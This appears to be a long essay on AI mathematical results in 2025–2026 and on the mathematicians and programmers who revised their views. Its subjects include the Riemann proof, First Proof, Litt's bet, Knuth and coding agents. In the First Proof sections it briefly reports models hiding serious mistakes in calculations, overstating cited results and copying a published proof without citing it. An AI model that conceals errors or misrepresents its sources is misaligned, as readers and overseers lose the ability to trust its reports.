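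These reactions came from volunteers within three days of the release, so they don't show what the average mathematician thought. Few of the writers besides Wu say what they had expected, so it is hard to tell who changed their mind about AI and who was shocked by the timing. Henry Wilton had not yet checked any of the proofs and expected that to take months, but most of his objections would apply even if every proof were correct. He argued that open problems give mathematicians goals and a measure of progress, and that OpenAI had used them up without warning. He also objected that OpenAI had named no authors and bypassed the journals.

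One objection seemed to be to the work itself. The Association for Human Mathematics said in a statement, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) imagines G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of unexpected formulas, though Aaronson does want mathematicians to hold AI companies to higher standards.

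### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers at a fairly regular average rate. The Riemann hypothesis implies that they deviate from that rate about as little as possible. Formally, it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on one particular line.

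On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics confirmed the proof a day later. Alpöge released no readable version. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said it would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the true figure was 60,000.

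In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) called the proof mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Move 37 was a move by the program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that looked strange but turned out to be excellent. The comparison is too generous to the proof in one respect, because Go players could study the move and learn from it. Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of the proof assistant Lean, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

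### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

By August, Gowers had developed his relief about the unit-distance result into a more general argument. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), he accepts that language models can prove difficult statements, but observes that almost all of their most famous successes were counterexamples. His examples are the unit-distance and Jacobian conjectures, the non-sofic group and the party problem.

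The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* summarises Gowers's explanation. Mathematicians can often find examples by trying many standard objects, building one step by step or choosing one at random. These methods suit a machine that has wide knowledge and can keep trying indefinitely. Gowers thinks that models lack a "nose", the sense of when an approach is getting somewhere and when to drop it. Models have little chance to learn this from published proofs, which leave out the dead ends. When he worked with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, sometimes five times in a row without obvious progress.

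It is not always clear what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. A logician could describe his proof as finding one number beyond which there are no exceptions, but nobody would call it a counterexample. Gowers also doubts that the non-sofic group qualifies, because few experts firmly believed that every group was sofic. He had no strong expectation about the party problem either, so that result did not overturn anything he believed.

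This matters a lot with only four cases. Suppose a quarter of AI's major results are counterexamples. The chance that four results picked at random would all be counterexamples is 0.4%, which would call for an explanation. But if only two of the four count, the pattern is unremarkable, since at least two out of four would be counterexamples about 26% of the time. Gowers was also looking at the most famous results, not a random sample.

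The October release provided a much larger sample. Leech and colleagues classed only 78 of its 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples, which contradicts the claim that AI mainly finds counterexamples. In December, the blogger djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis.

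Gowers had made the narrower claim that the strongest statements AI had proved did not match the strongest it had disproved. A count that treats all problems equally can't refute that, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does. The hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many points, AI helped prove it, and it is more famous than any conjecture AI had disproved. Gowers may well have been right in August. He expected models to keep improving quickly, and wrote that the post would probably soon be interesting mainly as a record of that month.

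Few experts try to refute a conjecture they believe, so a false one can stay open for decades even if a counterexample is within reach. The first AI system with enough knowledge, and able to search for long enough, would find such counterexamples before other results. This could also explain why counterexamples came early, without assuming any special weakness in AI. Bloom's account of why people missed the unit-distance counterexample fits this explanation well.

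It is harder to say whether models now have a "nose". By OpenAI's account, the October results each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which rules out a large number of agents working together. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens, and even the lower figure would fill several long books, so a model can still explore far more dead ends than a person could. Gowers's test is whether a model can produce a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had considered trying. Nobody can yet apply that test to the Riemann proof, because nobody understands its method.

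### Proofs that nobody understands

Some critics think this is a reason not to call it a proof at all. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs have traditionally both established that a theorem was true and let people grasp the ideas that made it true. A reader who follows a proof doesn't have to take anyone's word for the theorem. Lean can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why, so De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians should reconsider what they want from proofs.

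The mathematician David Bessis takes a similar view in *The fall of the theorem economy*, which opens with a remark by the Fields medallist Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. If Thurston is right, 17 million unread lines of code have so far produced very little mathematics.

One good reply is that the definition of "proof" doesn't affect what AI can do. A sceptic who had said that no AI system would help to settle the Riemann hypothesis was wrong, whether or not the 17 million lines count as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede's argument is about the value of the result, so it should hardly change anyone's confidence in claims about AI's ability to find correct proofs.

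Readers can partly check a formal proof themselves instead of just taking someone's word for it. Neal McBurnett downloaded the Lean proofs that OpenAI released in October and checked that they were internally consistent, although he did not claim to understand any of them. He had to trust Lean, and someone still has to confirm that each formal statement means what it should. But readers of ordinary proofs also rely on trust. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians depend on one another for results outside their expertise, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

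Mathematicians faced a similar situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases that nobody could work through by hand. Many people found the proof unsatisfying, but mathematicians now accept the theorem.

Understanding can also come after the proof. Terence Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs, until each theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Alpöge had earlier published a badly written argument about the six-dimensional sphere, and Quanta Magazine reports that Phillip Engel wrote a clearer account after doing all the computations he needed to convince himself. Someone at OpenAI had formally proved a version of the statement, but the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said that digesting the proof and connecting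 it to the formal one had only just begun. Digesting 60,000 pages could take much longer, or AI may have to do most of it.

The criticism also fits some AI proofs much better than others. Arul Shankar, one of the nine who commented on the unit-distance result, called that proof very "human" and quite well written. Alon and colleagues could explain it in a few pages, and it led Bloom and others to a new theorem, so it plainly gave people understanding. The Riemann proof has not done so yet, which is a serious shortcoming for anyone who hoped to use its ideas elsewhere. Aaronson argues that understanding is useful in practice because mathematicians who grasped the ideas in the October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. He adds that this matters less to anyone happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

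### When credit bears on ability

Many of the complaints about credit would be just as strong if AI were far better than every mathematician. Wilton's objection that OpenAI's papers name no authors is one example. Victor Wang, another of the nine, asked whether researchers who share their work freely also mean to give it to AI companies. This question is about fairness, and it matters more as the AI results become more valuable.

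Other complaints about credit do affect what a sceptic should believe. Wilton also wrote that OpenAI had not disclosed how it chose its problems or how often it failed, and nobody can estimate reliability without that information. Leech and colleagues' count of about 4,000 attempts provides some of it, but OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

The Navier–Stokes dispute is also about what AI can do. Buckmaster believes that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for the ideas behind the proof. The more of the achievement belongs to Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba, the less the proof shows about what AI can do without such a strategy to build on. Still, the agents took less than four days to close a gap that its discoverers had been unable to close. Nobody knows how far the agents would have got if no one had thought of the layers. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the experiment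 with a model that had never seen the two mathematicians' papers.

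## Mathematicians and theorists who changed their minds

Most of the mathematicians who reacted to the AI results of 2026 had never written down what they expected AI to do. Daniel Litt had written down his expectations and bet money on them, so others can check how far his view moved. Timothy Gowers, Donald Knuth, Terence Tao and Scott Aaronson have also published dated accounts of their views, though not all of them began as sceptics.

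### Litt's bet

On 9 March 2025, Litt made fun of inflated predictions about AI in a post on X, writing that AI would soon smell flowers for people and "be the flower too". In the discussion that followed, Tamay Besiroglu proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt would pay $750 if AI could write a paper worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics* by 2030, and would receive $250 if it could not.

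Besiroglu (2025) gives fuller terms for the bet in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The papers must be in number theory and as good as those the *Annals* published in 2025. The AI system gets no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge. Someone posting under Litt's name added that he understood the bet to require a repeatable ability, but that one autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis should also be enough.

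At those odds, Litt could expect to profit only if he put the chance of such papers below 25%. But he was not dismissing AI. In February 2025, in a comment that Willison reposted, he had pointed out that colleagues, Google and published papers, like AI, are wrong or incomplete in various ways. When he agreed to the bet, he wrote that AI would quite likely be involved in an *Annals*-level paper by 2030 but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own. He and Besiroglu disagreed mainly about autonomy and speed.

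### Ten unpublished lemmas

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions and challenged anyone to solve them with AI within about a week. Most of the questions were based on lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger one, from the mathematicians' own unfinished papers. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that they already had a proof of each, roughly five pages or less, which they had never put online or presented in a talk. They posted the proofs encrypted and released the key after the deadline.

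This design avoids several weaknesses of the usual benchmarks, most of which use contest questions. FrontierMath has harder problems, but each answer is a number or formula that a computer can mark, and OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to some of the solutions. First Proof asked for complete proofs, which experts had to read, and its questions had come up naturally in research. A model with little research ability might do well on familiar kinds of contest question, but it is much less likely to prove an unpublished lemma. The lemmas were also closer to the subject of Litt's bet, although proving one is still far from writing an *Annals* paper.

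Abouzaid and colleagues called the first round an experiment because it had obvious flaws. Its ten questions were too few for a precise score, and it had no formal marking scheme. The setters had also tried about twenty candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models, and the companies could keep those conversations for a few days or weeks. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a proof almost identical to the one for the ninth question already existed. An archived copy of one setter's website contained a sketch of the proof for the first question, though the models the setters tested could not fill in its gaps. Participants ran their own systems, so nobody could verify how much people had helped. OpenAI said mathematicians had given its models "expert feedback".

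| Who tried | Lemmas apparently proved |
|---|---|
| Setters, with public models | 2 |
| All public efforts combined | 3 |
| OpenAI, with in-house models | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, with its Aletheia agent | 6, one of them disputed |
| Everyone combined | up to 8, some only partly |

When the answers came out, Litt told Howlett that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions "from publicly available models". That forecast was accurate, though it would look badly wrong without the limit to public models. The surprise came from the companies' own systems, whose solutions experts needed time to check.

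Howlett began the first article, on 14 February, by saying that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. A month later, Howlett (2026) called the results surprising in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, and Litt said that the models had performed better than he expected. Litt also complained that they had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" and were "not very honest", because they hid serious mistakes in tedious calculations and overstated results from other papers.

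Between the two articles, on 20 February, Litt published an essay inspired by First Proof. "I now expect to lose this bet," he wrote, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). But he also said that he had slowly changed his timelines over the past year, so First Proof was one step among several. The whole change may not have required overwhelming evidence. Moving from just under 25% to just over 50% takes a combined likelihood ratio of only about 3. If Litt had started at 10%, he would have needed 9.

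### The second round

Sceptics could still have attributed the companies' success to hidden human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ruled this out in the second round, in May and June. They accepted only systems built on public models and allowed no interaction once a run had begun. People who contributed problems promised not to work for AI companies during the project. Without this help, AI systems still solved seven of the ten problems, compared with three for all the public efforts combined in February. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differed.

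The organisers had first tried the new problems on several ordinary models, with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten that made the final list. This makes the test harder than a random sample of research lemmas. However, some solutions relied heavily on earlier work. Three systems solved a geometry problem by translating the proof of a similar result that the problem's contributor had already published, and some of them copied that paper's terminology and even its labels without citing it. By contrast, one system solved a problem about random processes by a new route that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

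Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that the best single system scored six out of ten. The comparison in the title unfairly favours humans, because the organisers used only problems that a human had already solved, so people were bound to score ten out of ten.

### Why Litt conceded early

In early August, days after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems, Litt conceded his bet. He acknowledged that AI had not yet met the terms, but he expected it to do so very soon. If he had waited, he would have kept some chance of receiving $250 instead of paying $750. Since the difference was $1,000, even a 20% chance of winning would have been worth $200 to him. He was also the judge of the bet and could have been strict about the terms. Bryan Caplan, by contrast, did not concede his bet on economics exams even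 after he had changed his mind.

Litt told Be Giant that he had wrongly expected models to do mathematics in a more human way, so that a model able to write one kind of *Annals* paper could write all kinds. He said their best work instead covers "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He had also expected slower progress. In 2025 the models already had enormous knowledge, and a person who knew that much would almost certainly have been doing very good research, so Litt concluded that the models lacked other abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he thought, and others were unnecessary because the models could compensate with superhuman strengths.

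The point about unnecessary abilities also applies to other sceptics. In July 2025 Litt had listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles to AI research. Such a list may describe a model's weaknesses correctly but still be a poor basis for a forecast if the model can get the same result in another way. To change his mind, Litt didn't have to decide that the models had become good at everything on his list.

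### Gowers and the sumset problem

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, published on 8 May, Gowers (2026) announces a "fairly large revision" of his view of AI mathematics. He had given the model some questions from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson, because papers that raise many new questions usually contain a few that nobody has had time to try properly.

The questions are about sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers contains every sum of two numbers in the set, including each number added to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} gives five different sums, and {0, 1, 3} gives six. A set of *k* numbers gives at least 2*k* − 1 different sums and at most *k*(*k* + 1)/2, and every number of sums in between is possible. Nathanson had shown that each of these can be achieved with numbers smaller than 2^*k*, and asked whether smaller ones would be enough. For a set of 20 numbers,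 his limit is about a million.

ChatGPT took 17 minutes and 5 seconds to find a construction in which the largest number grows only like *k*², which is the best possible rate. Gowers thinks Nathanson's argument ultimately relies on powers of two, whose pairs all have different sums. ChatGPT instead used a well-known set with the same property but much smaller numbers. The improvement was neat, and probably easy for anyone who had looked at Nathanson's argument in the right way.

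Gowers then asked about sums of three, four or any fixed quantity of numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already found which totals are possible when the set is large, but his constructions used numbers that grew exponentially. Rajagopal considered ChatGPT's first improvement a routine modification of his work, but he was much more impressed by the next, which reduced the growth to a fixed power of *k*.

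Rajagopal's construction includes 0 and a chain of numbers such as 1, 4, 16 and 64, each four times the one before. This means that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 equals 4 + 0 + 0 + 0, and coincidences like this reduce the number of different sums by an amount he could control. But a long chain soon reaches enormous numbers. ChatGPT replaced it with many separate pairs, each made up of a number and four times that number, and chose the pairs so that they produced few other coincidences. This kept about half of the useful coincidences and needed much smaller numbers. Rajagopal would have been very proud to find the idea after a week or two, and as far as he could tell it was completely original.

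The work on this harder question took just under two hours, about two thirds of which ChatGPT spent writing up the results. Gowers judged that they would make a perfectly reasonable chapter in a doctoral thesis and said that his own mathematical input had been zero. Rajagopal, however, had built the framework and checked the answers, and he writes that he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether sets with small numbers could imitate his chains. If ChatGPT received that question before it produced the idea, Rajagopal had pointed it at the right target, though he did not know whether such sets existed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT could extend a recent result, but weaker evidence that it could have chosen the direction alone.

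Gowers also describes how mathematicians had found reasons not to be impressed. At first they could laugh off AI solutions to Erdős problems because the answers were already in the literature or followed easily from known results. Then models began to find easy arguments that people had missed. When a model produced something that looked clever, mathematicians often found precedents on closer inspection, so it was "still just about possible" to take comfort in thinking that the model was only combining existing ideas. Gowers points out that a lot of perfectly good human mathematics also consists of combining existing ideas.

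Each of these objections was reasonable given the results at the time, so the mathematicians who made them were not necessarily moving the goalposts. But anyone who had needed a new objection every few months had good reason to expect the latest one to fail too. Gowers drew roughly that conclusion and thought it almost certain that his comments would be out of date within months. OpenAI announced the unit-distance result twelve days after he made them.

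Gowers was more careful about other fields. Combinatorics starts from definite problems, but in some areas mathematicians explore a set of related ideas and have to judge which observations are interesting, and he did not know how well models would do that. He called July's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture the first AI solution outside his area to a problem big enough for him to have heard of it, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. By August he still thought the models' lack of a "nose" might hold them back, but that they would probably overcome this quite soon.

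### Knuth's shock

Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, had shown little interest in chatbots. In 2023, after a student put twenty of his questions to ChatGPT, Knuth wrote that he would leave such research to others and work on things that were "authentic and trustworthy". *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026), dated 28 February, opens with "Shock! Shock!" Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem Knuth had been working on for several weeks.

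The problem can be pictured as a cube of *m* × *m* × *m* rooms. Each room has three one-way doors, one to the next room along each dimension, and the door from the last room in a row leads back to the first. The task is to find three round trips that each visit every room once and together use every door once. Knuth had a solution for *m* = 3 and wanted a general method. His friend Filip Stappers found solutions by computer for every size from 4 to 16 and then gave the problem to Claude.

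Claude tried 31 approaches in about an hour. Several failed completely, and one came close before Claude showed that it could not work. The last produced a short program that gave correct routes for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers tested it on every odd size up to 101, and Knuth wrote a proof that it works for all odd sizes. He also found that there are exactly 760 solutions of the same general type, including Claude's.

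Stappers had to restart Claude after errors and keep reminding it to record its progress. When he asked for the even sizes, it got stuck and eventually could not run its own programs correctly. Within a week, other people had used OpenAI's models to solve those too. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof that its user said he had not edited.

Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". He did not say what his new opinions would be, and he ended by asking readers not to write to him about the subject so that he could get back to his book. He was clearly surprised, but he committed himself only to the claim that an AI system had solved this problem.

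### Tao and Aaronson

Terence Tao was optimistic about AI early on, though his statements are sometimes presented as a conversion. In a 2023 essay for Microsoft, he predicted that the AI of 2026, properly used, would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research. In September 2024 he compared OpenAI's o1 model to a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student, and thought that one or two further rounds of improvement might make it a competent one. In April 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians could now attack thousands of problems at once and study the results statistically, rather than working on one at a time.

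Much of this came true roughly on schedule, so Tao had less to revise than Litt did. The "trustworthy" part has proved less accurate. In August 2026 Tao described generative AI as inherently "ungrounded", because it aims for answers that look satisfactory and is unusually good at finding ones that look right but are wrong. Formal proof removes the risk of incorrect mathematics, but not of faulty explanations or citations.

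In that essay, Tao asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and to consider what mathematicians should value if it does. He says explicitly that he is not asking them to believe this or to want it, though the essay is easy to misread as an endorsement of strong claims about AI's capabilities. He writes that most of the public evidence comes from uncontrolled tests, with failures left unreported. The only result he cites on the question is the second round of First Proof.

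In September 2025, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in a paper he was writing with Freek Witteveen about the limits of quantum proof-checking. The model's first answer was wrong. Aaronson explained why, and after about half an hour of corrections it suggested a formula that worked. He thought he and Witteveen could have found it in a week or two, but said he would have called a student clever for suggesting it. He had tried similar problems on OpenAI's reasoning models a year before, with much worse results.

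That comparison is more informative than a single success because the same expert had tried the same kind of problem twice. Aaronson was already familiar with the technology, having spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI. By October 2026, when he wrote about OpenAI's mass release of papers, he took the models' ability for granted and discussed what human understanding would still be good for.

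### Their own problems and other people's

| | Whose problem | How the view changed | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litt | Other people's | Gradually, over 17 months | AI has done some high-quality research; progress will continue |
| Gowers | Nathanson's, in Gowers's own field | In steps, with a large one in May 2026 | The same, and models will often find easy arguments that people missed |
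| Knuth | His own | Suddenly, by his account | AI solved this problem |
| Tao | Mostly other people's | Little, since he expected progress in 2023 | Progress would continue; reliability still doubtful |
| Aaronson | His own | Over about a year | AI helped with his problem; newer models are much better |

When AI solves an expert's own problem, the expert has unusually good evidence about that one result. Knuth knew that weeks of work had not solved his problem, and he could check the answer himself. Tristan Buckmaster described a similar experience to Fortune (2026), saying that his work on fluid equations had gone slowly until several AI models helped.

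A single problem reveals little about AI's reliability or its ability in other fields, however much the expert cares about it. Litt and Gowers both drew broader conclusions than Knuth, using problems that weren't their own. Litt based his on ten lemmas in almost as many fields, and Gowers's main experiment used another mathematician's questions. A personal shock may get an expert's attention, while the expert's forecast depends more on a series of gradually improving results. Five people are too few to establish this, and they also differ in temperament and in how closely they had followed AI.

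None of the five accepted that AI could do all of mathematics reliably. Litt gave up the most, conceding a bet about the best papers in one field, but he insisted that the models still lacked many human skills.

### Accounts that nobody writes

People who try AI on a problem and get nonsense seldom publish an essay about it. Suppose that 1,000 mathematicians each give a model one open problem and that it solves 2% of them. If half of the 20 successes lead to a published account, but only 1% of the 980 failures do, readers will see about ten accounts of each kind. They might then guess that the model works half the time. Knuth heard about Claude's attempt because Stappers sent him news of a success. (To his credit, Stappers also told him about the failures on even sizes, and Knuth included them.)

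Journalists make a further selection when they choose which of the existing accounts to cover. Be Giant interviewed Litt because he had conceded, and wrote in its headline that he "suddenly changed his mind", although in February Litt had described a slow change. An expert who moved from 30% to 35% would probably not get an interview.

People can also remember a change of mind as neater than it was. In August 2026 Litt recalled having imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any. But in the comments on Besiroglu's forecasting question, an account in Litt's name had asked what should happen if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not others. He may have thought this unlikely, which would fit both statements, but the comment shows that he had considered the possibility he later described as a surprise. His forecast of two or three lemmas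 was also published only after the answers were out, whereas the bet was public from the start.

Regular notes avoid much of this trouble. Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan wrote one about language models in mathematics in 2025 and another in August 2026. In the second, Pixton (2026) reports that 2026 was probably the year when some conversations with models began, on balance, to improve his understanding of mathematics, but that the effect was still relatively small. He found them useful mainly for coding. Litt also conceded in August 2026. The two accounts are compatible because a model can solve famous problems without helping a particular mathematician much with his own.

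## AI researchers and programmers who changed their minds

Daniel Litt could point to a bet he lost, and Timothy Gowers to a new construction he saw. People who change their minds about AI as a whole can seldom point to one thing, because no single theorem or score would show that machines will soon be smarter than people. They usually describe a mixture of a system they tried, a trend they had underestimated and an argument they had not taken seriously.

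### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. That month he shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

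Hinton gave MIT Technology Review two main reasons for changing his mind. The first was that GPT-4 seemed to know hundreds of times more than any one person, although he estimated that it had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain. He had regarded artificial neural networks as poor imitations of the brain for 40 years, but he now concluded that GPT-4's learning procedure might be better than the brain's. The second reason was that identical copies of a digital model can each study different material and then pool what they have learned almost instantly, whereas people have to explain things to one another in words.

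The argument about copies didn't depend on any new result, and Hinton could have made it ten years earlier. It began to alarm him once he stopped believing the networks learned badly. LeCun knows the technology about as well, but he still thinks language models learn inefficiently, so the same argument gives him much less reason to worry.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that many leading researchers, himself included, had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could take a few years or a few decades. ChatGPT prompted his change of mind, though it took him some months of thinking after the release. He already knew the arguments about risk, and has since said that he neglected them partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. If so, the evidence had been building up for some time before he let it affect him, and ChatGPT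 contributed less to his change of mind than it is credited with.

Of the three changes of mind, Douglas Hofstadter's has the clearest dates. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 was hollow beneath a flashy surface. He and a colleague had asked it when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a date. A year later he said in a podcast interview that it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. He described a long series of surprises, including chess, Go, machine translation and chatbots, so he was reacting to a trend. He still thought little of GPT-4's prose, and that July he complained in The Atlantic about a passage it had written in his voice.

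### Programmers between November and February

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and a former head of AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents "just don't work". He expected fixing their faults to take about a decade. Four months later he wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) copied to his blog, that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

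His statements conflict less than they seem to. In October he was talking about agents that could do an employee's job, which would need to remember what they learned and use a computer as people do. An agent that writes good code meets only part of that standard, so he could still expect the rest to take a decade. But he had also said in October that coding agents were of little use for his own project, and he clearly reversed that opinion. By his account, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December.

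Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, and David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, also left dated statements from before and after they changed their minds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | October 2025: agents don't work | February 2026: coding agents have basically worked since December |
| Sanfilippo | July 2025: use AI through chat and stay in control, because it writes fragile code when left alone | January 2026: for most projects, writing the code yourself no longer makes sense |
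| Hansson | July 2025: kept AI in a separate window and typed the code himself | January 2026: recommended supervised agents, but not unsupervised ones for professional work |

Sanfilippo based his new view on jobs he had just given to an agent, such as fixing Redis tests that failed only occasionally. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) includes the account of a programmer with almost four decades of experience who wrote code by hand for the last time in late 2025, without realising it then. In *My personal tipping point*, levon003 (2026) was less cheerful about the change, but hoped to laugh at their fears in a few years. They also recommended reading Hofstadter's interview.

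### How use changed their minds

Many of these programmers credit Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. Anthropic said at the time that testers could now do tasks that had been nearly impossible a few weeks earlier. Willison (2026) writes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that this claim held up, but he was less sure on the day of the release. He had done two days of substantial work with Opus 4.5, and when his early access ran out, he continued at the same pace with the older Sonnet 4.5. He took this as a sign that new models had become hard to tell apart.

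Five weeks later, in his review of 2025, Willison (2025) still chose the quiet February release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the year's most important event. On 4 January he wrote that the November models had crossed "an invisible capability line". He and many others had tried the tools over the December holidays, and by January they were ready to use them for real work. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code generally got things right the first time. He hadn't used it every day with earlier models because they needed so much correction.

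Accounts differ on which models were responsible. In January Willison named OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as one of the November models, though OpenAI released it in December, and Fowler's entry from May repeats this. By September, in his talk *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison named GPT-5.1 instead. If people who follow AI for a living are unsure which model changed their minds, the change probably didn't come from reading about one result.

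Programmers can change their working habits suddenly even if the models improve gradually. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes ten minutes. If the agent fails, the programmer spends another 40 minutes cleaning up and then does the job by hand. With an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, the job takes 70 minutes on average, so the programmer is better off without it. At 60% it takes 50 minutes, and at 90% it takes 20. A programmer who was right to refuse an agent can therefore have good reason to use one regularly after a fairly small improvement.

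The programmers may have exaggerated how much time they saved, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, but they could at least check that the agents' code worked. Companies and individuals also started paying for the tools in large numbers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February. Some of the growth may instead have come from word of mouth among programmers and from the lower price, since Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as the previous Opus.

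### Willison's next two turning points

Willison dates his second turning point to June and July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. He defines this class of models as able to solve a problem by brute force if the user sets a goal and provides the right tools. He once gave two of them access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of a beep to within about 40 centimetres.

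The third, in September and October, was about 3D modelling and computer games. In August he had asked Fable 5 for a game about a raccoon heist, which played badly, and a version by an OpenAI model became dull after 90 seconds. On 25 September he used these examples in a talk to reassure people that designing a fun game still needed a human. He changed his mind after he told Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released three days before the talk, to make one of his strategy games much more fun. The model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

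So the model that refuted his claim was already available when he made it. He had tested its predecessors himself and reported the results honestly, but the evidence was weeks old. (It is one person's judgement of fun, though he says that people at two later conferences showed him games that also seemed worth playing.)

Willison has been using Claude Fable 5.2 for the past few weeks and can't yet decide whether it is a fourth turning point or another small improvement. He had the same trouble deciding about Opus 4.5 at first.

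### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released the long-awaited GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it disappointed many people. Gary Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Zuckerman (2025) reports in *Govern or Be Governed* that Marcus told a conference in October that chatbots had been getting a free ride because people assumed they would keep improving. That year, some forecasters who had expected very fast progress also moved their predicted dates later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years.

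Revising some beliefs after GPT-5 was reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that AI was about to improve abruptly. If GPT-5 had a 60% chance of being a spectacular leap in that case and a 10% chance otherwise, the lack of a leap should have lowered the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 10%.

GPT-5 was weak evidence that the existing trend had ended. Its name made GPT-4 the obvious comparison, but OpenAI had released several better models in between. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate. The figure for OpenAI's o3, released less than four months before, was about an hour and a half, so the improvement was close to the long-run trend. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5 had taken less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, so it was a poor test of whether larger training runs still help.

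The prediction that progress would stall did badly. Opus 4.5 came out less than four months after GPT-5, and by the following spring the AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo leads, had moved its forecast dates earlier again.

### Forecasters who publish their revisions

The group forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, which it defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

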